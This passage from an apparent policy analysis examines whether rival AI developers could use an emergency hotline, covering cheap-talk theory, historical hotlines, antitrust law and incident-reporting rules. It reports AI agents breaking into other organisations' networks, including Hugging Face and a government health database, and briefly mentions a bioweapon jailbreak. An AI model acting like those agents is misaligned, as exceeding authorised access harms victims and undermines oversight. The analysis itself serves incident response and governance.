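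If the company wanted to mislead its rival by five weeks or more, the rival would learn nothing from any message about the date. A reassurance can therefore be useful between companies whose interests nearly coincide, if it is vague, but it is least useful when a lead of a few weeks matters most.

A promise adds another difficulty, which Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discuss in *Cheap Talk* (1996). Suppose a company tells its rival, "We will run all our planned safety tests." The numbers below are invented payoffs for the company.

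| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| Company rushes, if customers value safety | 3 | 2 |
| Company rushes, if customers reward whoever is first | 5 | 2 |

Where customers value safety, the company gets 4 by keeping its promise and 3 by breaking it, as long as the rival believes the promise and tests too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. Where customers reward whoever is first, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. The company gets 5 by breaking its promise, so the promise is worthless.

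But even a self-committing promise isn't fully convincing. A company that has already decided to rush would make the same promise, because it still gets 3 rather than 2 if its rival tests fully. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the recipient to believe it only when it is true, so this promise isn't self-signalling in either market.

It is disputed which market the developers are in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that recruits, and sometimes customers, reward responsible companies strongly enough to make competitors follow. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The effect on recruitment is plausible, but Amodei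 has an obvious interest in claiming it, and his account concerns practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate would find it much harder to notice a cut in internal testing.

### Honesty as a reputation

The political scientist Anne Sartori gives another reason to tell the truth. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), she asks why diplomats' words have any effect when they could easily bluff, and answers that a state caught bluffing has trouble getting others to believe it in its next dispute. Governments therefore often concede minor issues when they could have bluffed, so that others will believe them on important ones.

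Suppose a company would earn $100 million by giving a rival a false reassurance about a release date, but would lose future credibility worth $200 million if the lie were discovered. The chance of discovery is 80%, because everyone notices when the company releases a model. The expected loss is $160 million, so the company does better by telling the truth. With the same stakes, a company that falsely denies having copied a rival's model might face only a 10% chance of discovery. Its expected loss would then be $20 million, less than it would earn by lying.

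Reputation also stops deterring lies when the prize is large enough. If a lie would win a decisive lead worth $1 billion, the $160 million hardly matters. A commenter called Afterimage made a similar argument about Anthropic under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026). Afterimage did not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because until then he would be throwing away trust "for very minor gains".

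Companies have a strong incentive to be honest with each other in ordinary competition, but a weak one in the situation that worries people most. A reputation for honesty also takes time to build. The leaders of the main developers know each other well, but that does not always lead to trust, and rivals may trust a company's word less after its chief executive leaves.

### Why an alert is easier to believe

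An alert such as "our agent is inside your network" comes close to being self-signalling, meaning that the sender would want it believed only if it were true. A developer whose agent really was inside a rival's network would want the rival to act before the damage grew. A false alert would waste only a few hours of the rival's time, and it would give the rival's lawyers a written admission of something the sender had not done. The recipient can also check the alert, as Moscow checked Johnson's claim about the aircraft carriers in 1967.

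A rival would find it hard to trust a reassurance such as "we will not release anything for six weeks." A company about to release a model has at least as much reason to send that message as an honest company does, and the rival can't confirm it until the six weeks are over.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claim is true once somebody has made it, so it can be used to quantify the difference. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

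| Message | Chance it is true, before the message | Chance of sending it if true | Chance of sending it if false | Chance it is true, after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance from a company that would lie | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Reassurance from a company that seldom lies | 80% | 100% | 10% | 98% |
| Alert about the sender's own agent | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% | 98% |

The first reassurance doesn't change what the rival believes, because the rival would have received it either way. After the alert, the rival can be almost certain of a break-in that it would otherwise have thought very unlikely. The alert is this convincing because companies would rarely send a false one, even though the sender would report only half of its real break-ins.

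A company that wants to disrupt a competitor's launch could, however, falsely report that somebody else's agent is in the competitor's network. The sender admits no fault, and the recipient may spend launch week searching its servers. Requests to shut down a training run or send over logs also deserve more suspicion than a message that names a server and a time, which the recipient can check quickly. The recipient should make quick checks at once, but look for evidence before agreeing to larger requests.

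Many alerts also contain a reassurance, such as "Our agent got into your network, and it took nothing important." The admission is easy to believe, but the company would want its rival to accept the reassurance whether or not it was true. The rival should respond to the intrusion within minutes but wait for its own investigation before accepting that nothing important was taken.

Reassuring rivals also makes a company's later silence revealing. If a company tells its rivals in March and June that it has no release planned, then declines to answer in September, they will infer that a release is planned. A company that expects to have secrets later may therefore prefer never to give reassurances, even while it has nothing to hide.

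### Anthropic's training delay

A company can try to make a reassurance more believable by doing something expensive. Economists call such an act a costly signal if honest companies can afford it but deceivers can't. Anthropic announced a possible example on 30 November 2026. StanislavKrym quotes a passage from Amodei's essay saying that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted it.

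The delay seems like a large sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to projects including alignment.

The effect on AI progress may be much smaller. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because research continues in the meantime. They think their model slightly underestimates this effect. They expect a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to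 improve the next one. If Anthropic kept to this throughout a period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The estimate of two or three days covers only the effect on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could still lose money, because a product that reaches customers six weeks late can lose sales even if the research behind it has barely slowed. But the estimate weakens the signal, because a company that didn't intend to slow its research could also accept this kind of delay.

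Investors were not alarmed either. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, and the essay also proposed legislation that would bind competitors. Still, a less sincere company might want to copy an announcement that raises the share price.

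Outsiders also can't easily tell whether there was a delay at all. Another commenter on LessWrong, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is reasonable, since more than 100 people have new jobs because of the decision and many of them have friends at other developers.

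Anthropic's record does not settle the question. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

Verification would help more than a larger sacrifice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September, after an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Later that month, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. He calls this the key step in checking commitments about pace, and Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

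An evaluator who already works inside a company could also confirm a narrow reassurance to a rival, such as that no release is scheduled for the next six weeks, without revealing anything else. The rival would then have to trust the evaluator instead of a competitor. The evaluator could not vouch for plans the company had not yet made, and would need permission to talk to the rival.

Actions that build credibility, such as delaying training by six weeks, take too long to make an urgent hotline message more convincing. A company has to earn that credibility in public beforehand and hope that a rival remembers it when the message arrives.

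### Emergency phones between internet operators

Internet providers have faced a similar problem for decades. Each large network announces to the others which internet addresses it can reach. An engineer's mistake can cause one company's network to announce addresses that belong to another, which sends traffic to the wrong place. The affected company then needs to reach someone at the first who understands the problem and can fix it.

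From 2002 to 2015, the non-profit Packet Clearing House ran a phone network for this purpose, INOC-DBA, which directly connected the control rooms and security teams of internet companies. According to its *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A*, a caller dialled the number that already identified the other network on the internet, and all the phones in that organisation rang. Nobody could call in from the ordinary telephone system, and participation was free. Unlike the line between Washington and Moscow, INOC-DBA also allowed informal and non-emergency calls.

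INOC-DBA's closed membership was meant to help callers be believed. On an ordinary support line, staff could not easily tell an expert reporting a real fault from other callers. Steenbergen (2006), in *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?*, joked that engineers needed a universally recognised way to say they were certified to know what they were talking about. Packet Clearing House wrote that users liked INOC-DBA because its callers were "pre-screened for clue".

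At its best, the system worked well between competitors. Wayne Gustavus, a Verizon engineer, had used it a few times for problems with other providers. In *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?* (Gustavus, 2006), he describes the calls as "quite successful", with much faster results than going through the other company's usual channels. Verizon had put the phones in its control room, with its escalation team and on his desk.

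Other operators had less success with the phones. In September 2015, after a complaint that one network had hijacked another's addresses, operators on a North American mailing list discussed whether anyone still used them. Bob Evans, the chief technology officer of an internet provider, recalled that his phone had never rung and that nobody had answered the few times he needed it: "So after a while I too ignored it." Packet Clearing House's reply, Todd (2015), *PCH.net questions and thoughts*, quotes his message. Another engineer, quoted in Evans (2015), *Do you have INOC-DBA set up?*, had received three calls. Two were silent, presumably because of firewalls, and the third was a test.

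Packet Clearing House had also run short of money for the system. Todd said that it was moving to new software and that nobody could add users in the meantime. He said the phones were more popular in Latin America, and in the same year Brazil's national computer emergency response team, CERT.br, took over administering the system. CERT.br still listed an INOC-DBA number in January 2026. In the same document, the team states that it does not accept incident reports by telephone and that it works from nine to six on weekdays.

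These are a few recollections from engineers who cared enough to write to a mailing list, so we can't tell from them how often the calls succeeded. But none of the engineers complained about rivalry or dishonesty. Callers wanted to report faults that were hurting their own networks, so L was large and c was close to zero, and the recipient could easily check a bad announcement. The calls failed because nobody answered, which made Δp zero, and each unanswered call gave people like Evans less reason to answer their own phones.

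A hotline would be easier for AI developers in one respect, because five or six companies can check within a day whether everyone answers, while INOC-DBA relied on a great many companies to keep a phone working and staffed. A line that also reached possible victims, such as Hugging Face, would be closer to INOC-DBA's situation. INOC-DBA was also never tested by the hardest kind of call, in which a company reports its own mistake before the other side has noticed. The engineers' experience is therefore a good guide to whether people would pick up, but not to whether a developer would confess.

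### A near miss in orbit

In August 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) learned that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might collide with Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. The incident shows what happened to a warning when both sides wanted to avoid a collision. It can't show how rivals behave, because ESA is a public agency and does not compete with SpaceX for customers.

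ESA contacted the Starlink team on Wednesday 28 August, according to ESA (2019), and heard within a day that SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite. The collision risk was then about 1 in 50,000, below the 1 in 10,000 at which operators normally act. It rose above that threshold on Thursday evening. By Sunday ESA estimated it at about 1 in 1,000 and decided to move its own satellite, Aeolus. Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, less than an hour before the predicted encounter, and passed safely.

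SpaceX did not respond to the higher risk because a bug in its on-call paging system kept its operator from seeing the later messages, according to a company statement quoted in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. The company put the final risk at 1.69 in 1,000, or about 1 in 590, somewhat higher than ESA's figure.

SpaceX was slow to comment at first, partly because ESA's tweets about the manoeuvre came on an American public holiday. Its silence gave the impression that it had been "somehow intransigent", which The Space Review later corrected. A similar misunderstanding between two AI developers could last longer and do more harm, because each would already half expect the other to behave badly.

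The one message that got through was SpaceX's reassurance that it would not move Starlink 44. ESA believed it, and could plan a manoeuvre without worrying that the satellite would dodge in the same direction. The theory of cheap talk predicts this, because SpaceX would also have lost a satellite in a collision and so had no reason to mislead ESA about where Starlink 44 would be.

But the reassurance was out of date by Thursday. SpaceX had based it on a risk of 1 in 50,000. If its operator had seen the new figure and moved the satellite without telling ESA, relying on the old answer could have been dangerous. A reassurance between developers should therefore include an expiry date and a promise to report any changes. The recipient also needs to know whether silence means that nothing has changed or that nobody is reading its messages.

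### Working together against copying

Rival AI developers already share some information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. The American companies suspected Chinese competitors of doing this on a large scale, in breach of their terms of service.

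In September their cooperation became more relevant to a hotline. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Business Index's claim about weeks of phone calls is therefore probably right, at least in substance.

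Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to found a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would operate without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

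These companies can talk to each other when they want to, but they may not be as open about their own failures. A developer that tells its rivals which accounts are copying its model admits only that it is a target. All three companies lose if the copying continues, and each may learn something from the other two. Because the loss from continued copying (L) is large and the cost of sharing the information (c) is tiny, even a selfish company would take part. Its participation is therefore little evidence of what it would do when c is $80 million.

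The disclosures of summer 2026 are better evidence. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins that neither had noticed, when it could probably have kept quiet for some time. That was candid, but Anthropic had started looking only after OpenAI's announcement, when everyone was paying attention and a failed cover-up would have been especially damaging. OpenAI and Meta also admitted to break-ins by their own models. The counterevidence is the 2023 theft of OpenAI's design details, which its executives kept from the public, and, if Huxiu's account is accurate, the RubyGems uploads.

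There is no public sign in any of these cases that a developer warned its rivals before it told everyone else. Perhaps nobody thought to call, or the companies saw no benefit in it. A developer whose agent has broken into a rival's systems would have more reason to call than one with a lesson to share, because the rival will probably find the agent eventually. A company is least likely to call competitors about a fault of its own that they may also have, which is the kind of call that would have helped Meta in July.

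The planned standards body could make such calls more likely if it required members to warn each other promptly and punished those that didn't. Nobody has yet specified what enforcement powers it would have. In the invented example, a penalty would have to add at least $30 million to the expected cost of silence before the developer would call.

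## What competitors may lawfully tell each other

A penalty for staying silent will not make a company call a rival if its lawyers think the call is illegal. In the United States, their main worry is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less. The law does not ban rivals from talking or from setting up a phone line. But if two companies talk in private and then both postpone a product, a customer can allege that they agreed to the delay, and the companies will have to explain what they said.

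### How a conversation becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, makes it illegal for companies to restrain trade by contract or conspiracy, and an unwritten understanding is enough. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, so courts condemn them without considering the reasons. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and, usually, limiting output. A company that promises a rival to hold back a model is arguably limiting output.

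Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, applies these rules to AI developers in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He wants more cooperation on safety but considers some kinds much riskier than others.

| What the companies do | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Pause because a law requires it | None |
| Pause, each by its own decision | Little, because there is no agreement |
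| Test each other's models or share incident reports | Probably not serious |
| Exchange release dates or pricing plans | A concern even without a formal agreement, because it makes coordination easier |
| Promise a shared auditor to pause when any company's model fails a test | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one company's failure would still hold back another's product |
| Promise each other to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |

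Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) cites an association of engineers that banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. However, a joint pause works only if the companies commit to it, notify each other and check that everyone has stopped, and these steps help prove that they had an agreement.

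A plaintiff needs very little to start a case. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in September on behalf of paying users across the country. They allege that the companies reached most of their agreement to slow down on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down independently.

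An antitrust case based only on public statements looks weak. Courts have held that competitors who merely watch each other and behave alike have not made an agreement. A private offer to delay, followed by an acceptance, would be much better evidence of one.

Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If an agreed delay cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million if they lost the case. Even a 5% chance of losing would be an expected cost of $30 million, before legal fees.

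### Where the agencies and Congress stand

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, had joint guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work. Frontier developers would have had trouble qualifying for either because there are so few of them.

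The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents had asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. New guidelines would be useful, but they would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who bring most antitrust cases.

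Companies have firmer protection for some alerts. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, they do not violate antitrust law by sharing information about a cyber threat or helping each other investigate and stop one. A warning about a runaway agent fits this description well. The exemption does not extend to prices, customer lists or "future competitive planning", so it would not cover a release date.

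Congress has kept extending this law for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and a temporary extension ran until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further extension to 11 December 2026.

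Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that companies kept sharing information during the uncertainty of the 2025 lapse, but more slowly (CNAS (2026)). A director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported that lawyers joined discussions more often before companies shared anything. This evidence is a handful of remarks from people in the industry, and nobody seems to have measured the delay. But even a few hours of legal review would matter on a hotline, since OpenAI's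 agents took over much of Hugging Face's network in less than 13 hours.

If the law lapses again, alerts won't become illegal. Courts would judge them under the rule of reason, and helping a rival remove an intruder hardly reduces competition. The companies should therefore write hotline rules that would be lawful without the exemption.

### Sorting the messages

| Message | Antitrust risk | Reason |
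|---|---|---|
| "Our agent is in your network" | Likely safe | It helps the recipient stop an attack and needs no information about products |
| "We have found a flaw that affects your model" | Doubtful | It depends on the flaw and on what the sender asks for |
| "We are not about to release this model" | Doubtful | It reveals a future release plan |
| "We will delay if you will" | Dangerous | It offers to limit output in return for a promise |

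A warning about a flaw that lets outsiders steal data or take over a server should fall under the cyber exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, because that endangers people and not necessarily a computer system. Sharing the jailbreak would probably still be lawful under the rule of reason. Antitrust risk arises if the sender also proposes that both developers hold their releases until they have fixed the flaw. It is safer to send only the technical details and let the recipient decide alone what to do about them.

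An offer to delay can be a legal problem even if the rival never answers. The FTC has pursued companies for inviting a competitor to collude, as it did with U-Haul in 2010. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic's training delay in November carries much less legal risk, because the company delayed voluntarily and did not make the delay conditional on a rival doing the same.

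Privately reassuring a competitor about a release date is legally risky, which is another reason to do it publicly. Plaintiffs can use public statements too, though, as the September lawsuit shows.

Reserving the line for emergencies reduces legal risk because it limits what people say on it. Companies can send alerts on a standard form that has fields only for the technical details the victim needs, and none for prices or launch dates. Lawyers could approve the form once, in advance, and the engineer on duty could then send it at any hour without consulting them. A court that later read the log would find a few messages a year, each about an incident confirmed by server records. If the companies also used the line for complaints and general discussion, a plaintiff might have hundreds of messages to quote from.

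An alert can still reveal too much. OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face mentioned a more capable pre-release model, and an engineer could easily include the same detail in a private warning. The sender should leave out the model's name and release plans unless the victim needs them to defend itself. The security staff who receive the alert should not pass it to colleagues who set prices or release dates.

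### Who may read the message later

An antitrust exemption does not remove the other legal risk, which is that a company admits a fault by sending the message. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant messages from the other, and a company's own statements are generally admissible against it. Copying in a lawyer does not make a message to a rival confidential. Wiley Connect lists protection of attorney-client privilege among the 2015 law's provisions, but that provision concerns what companies give to the federal government. The law also does not excuse the break-in itself.

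A lawsuit of 12 November 2026 shows how plaintiffs can use what companies disclose. Four advocacy groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the break-in at Hugging Face and stresses that OpenAI discovered it only days later. It then describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

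*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also rely on the companies' acknowledgements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. The court has not yet decided whether any of this breaks California law. But a company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise executives to say less, and private messages between engineers are likely to be blunter than executives' public statements.

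In one of the two lawsuits, the subscribers argue that the companies broke the law by agreeing to slow down, while in the other, the advocacy groups argue that the companies are breaking it by carrying on. A message such as "this model frightens us, and we will wait if you do" would help both sets of plaintiffs. If the advocacy groups won, the antitrust problem would presumably disappear, because a company that stops under a court order has not made an agreement with its rivals.

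If a company told shareholders that its safeguards were working and told a rival the same week that it had lost control of an agent, the shareholders could also use the second statement to challenge the first.

The log could also help the company that keeps it. If an alert arrived at 2:10 am and the company had shut the agents out by 2:40, the log would be good evidence of care. But if the alert arrived on Friday and nobody opened it until Monday, the company would look worse than if it had never joined the hotline. Lawyers may therefore resist a promise to staff the hotline around the clock, even though it is of little use without that promise.

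However, sending an alert adds less risk than it first appears, because the company's server records already show what its agents did and a court can order the company to produce them. The alert adds a record of when staff knew and how they described the problem. If the alert is a standard form with fields for a server name and a time, the engineer filling it in has no reason to speculate about who was at fault.

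### Protections, and what they might hide

The simplest protection, which needs no new law, is a set of rules written by the companies' lawyers: approved forms, a list of forbidden subjects, and permission for the engineer on duty to send an alert without asking. The companies could also submit the rules to the Department of Justice for a "business review". The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have not tried this because an answer declining to say would leave them worse off. A hotline limited to security alerts ought to be an easy case, but even after a favourable answer, the department could change its mind or someone else could sue.

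A neutral operator could run the line, reject messages that do not fit the forms and keep the log. This would make it harder for executives to slip in an offer to delay, and a court might trust the operator's records more than the companies' own. An unlawful message would still be unlawful if it went through the operator, as Felstead's doubts about a shared auditor suggest. Using an operator would also add a step to sending an urgent warning and give plaintiffs another organisation from which to demand documents.

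Felstead suggests that Congress go further by expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, under which courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss, which would cut the $30 million in the example above to $10 million. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so he proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

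He also supports a broader exemption modelled on the cyber law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one, which would protect the exchange of information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" if the purpose is to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. This wording is worryingly broad, because two companies could argue that their release dates relate to such a risk on the grounds that racing makes accidents more likely. The draft would let the Department of Justice and the FTC seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct, but customers who had already overpaid because of it would apparently get no money back.

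Amodei has asked for something smaller, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. He is probably right about alerts, but may not be right about an agreement between rivals to delay.

Opponents doubt that a waiver would stay narrow. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking to slow down together would also save money by competing less. That concern applies much less to an exemption for telling a victim which passwords to cancel.

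Another worry is that protection from liability would let companies settle incidents among themselves without the public ever hearing of them. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 theft of its design details, which shows that companies can be tempted to keep incidents private. If a law barred courts from seeing anything said on the hotline, a company might send an alert to make embarrassing facts inadmissible.

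US law on air crashes offers a compromise. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but the facts its investigators collect remain available. Congress could similarly provide that an alert is not an admission of fault, while leaving the server records open to victims and courts. The protection should apply only to messages about an incident under way, and it should end if the company does not disclose the incident publicly within, say, 30 days. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in a day after identifying its models as the source, and Anthropic did so after six days, so this deadline would not be hard to meet.

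## Connecting regulators and governments

A developer that doesn't want to admit a problem to a rival could call a regulator instead. A regulator doesn't sell a competing model, and a company that stops its agents on an official's orders has not made an agreement with a competitor. The regulator could also warn victims outside the industry, such as Hugging Face, or warn other developers without naming the caller. But it can punish the caller, so a company that expects a fine may delay calling.

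### Calling someone who can fine you

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in July 2026. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

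Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

It is too simple to conclude that candour gets a company investigated, because Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, the secret might not have lasted, and the Commission could hardly ignore what the companies had announced. A company lawyer could still easily reach that conclusion. There is no public sign that coming forward earned either company any leniency in Brussels, and the next developer whose agent ends up somewhere it should not be will notice that.

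A regulator can make calling more attractive by promising a smaller fine to companies that call. Let F be the fine for a company that stays silent and is found out, f the fine for one that calls, and q the chance that silence is found out. If nothing else matters to the company, it calls when

f < q × F

If F is $500 million and a concealed incident is discovered half the time, f has to be below $250 million. In general, the discount has to be larger than the chance that the incident stays hidden. When the victim is already investigating and q is 80%, any discount above 20% is enough, but when only the company's own logs record what happened and q is 10%, the regulator has to waive more than 90% of the fine. A regulator therefore has to promise something close to immunity for the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover.

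Near-immunity gives developers less reason to be careful. A regulator could limit this problem by reducing penalties only when a developer calls within hours of discovering a failure, and not for a second failure of the same kind.

Another way is to prevent governments from using a company's warning to punish it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly does this by barring governments from using threat information a company shares under the law to regulate that company's lawful activities. The protection doesn't cover unlawful activities, though, and breaking into someone's server is usually unlawful.

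Reassurances are easier to believe when they go to a regulator. A rival has to take "we are not about to release this model" on trust, while the European Commission can demand documents and test the model itself. The Commission could not share much of what it found with the rival, but it could address a rumour if both companies trusted it.

### The red phone in the control room

American nuclear power plants have had an emergency telephone link to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for more than four decades. It was set up in response to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor began to fail at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. According to *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979), plant staff phoned the NRC's regional office about three hours later and got an answering service, which could not reach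 the duty officer because he was on his way to work. The office learned of the accident shortly before eight, when its staff came in.

Two days later, poor communication nearly caused an evacuation of the surrounding towns. NRC officials at headquarters had estimated that a release from the plant might expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem of radiation an hour. Moments later they heard that somebody at the plant had measured exactly that level, and they recommended an evacuation. But a helicopter had taken the reading directly above the plant's stack, where the radiation was far stronger than on the ground. The governor did not order the full evacuation, though he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. Someone in the control room could probably have corrected the mistake in a minute.

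Within about a year the NRC had dedicated lines from the plants to an operations centre that it staffs around the clock. The official name is the Emergency Notification System, but people in the industry call it the red phone, with more justification than in the case of the Washington–Moscow line. The NRC's rules set out when a plant has to use it:

| Event at the plant | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | Immediately after telling state and local authorities, and within 1 hour |
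| For example, the reactor shuts itself down automatically while running | 4 hours |
| For example, a safety barrier is seriously degraded | 8 hours |
| Written report on the event | 60 days |

Nuclear plant operators must be able to decide within 15 minutes whether their instruments show an emergency. If the NRC asks, the plant must keep the line open continuously so that officials can question the control room staff. The plant submits a written report about two months later, after it has had time to work out what went wrong.

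The NRC receives several hundred notifications a year from reactors and from other users of radioactive material, such as hospitals. Most are about events that would not alarm people nearby. A security chief with other work to do could not handle that many calls, but the NRC has duty officers whose job is to answer them. Plants also regularly withdraw notifications when further analysis shows that the event did not meet the threshold. Because a mistaken call does little harm, an operator in doubt can call first and check later.

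The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the companies that call it to report problems. Calling late is also a violation. When the NRC calculates a fine, it gives credit to a company that found the problem itself and fixed it promptly. The duty officers who answer the phone do not set the penalties. Plants do call, so the threat of punishment does not by itself make a reporting line useless.

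The comparison makes AI developers look better than they are in some respects. A reactor has licensed operators watching its instruments day and night, while OpenAI's security staff were not alerted until eight days after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The NRC can also shut a reactor down, and it keeps inspectors at every plant, so an operator who hid an emergency would probably be caught quickly, which makes q high. q will stay lower for AI developers until outside evaluators work inside more of the companies, and even then an evaluator may not see every test.

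### Reports due in days

AI developers have legal duties to report incidents, but the deadlines are much longer than the NRC's. The EU's deadlines come mostly from a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Developers that have not signed it must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
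| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York: RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same events | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
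| European Union: AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

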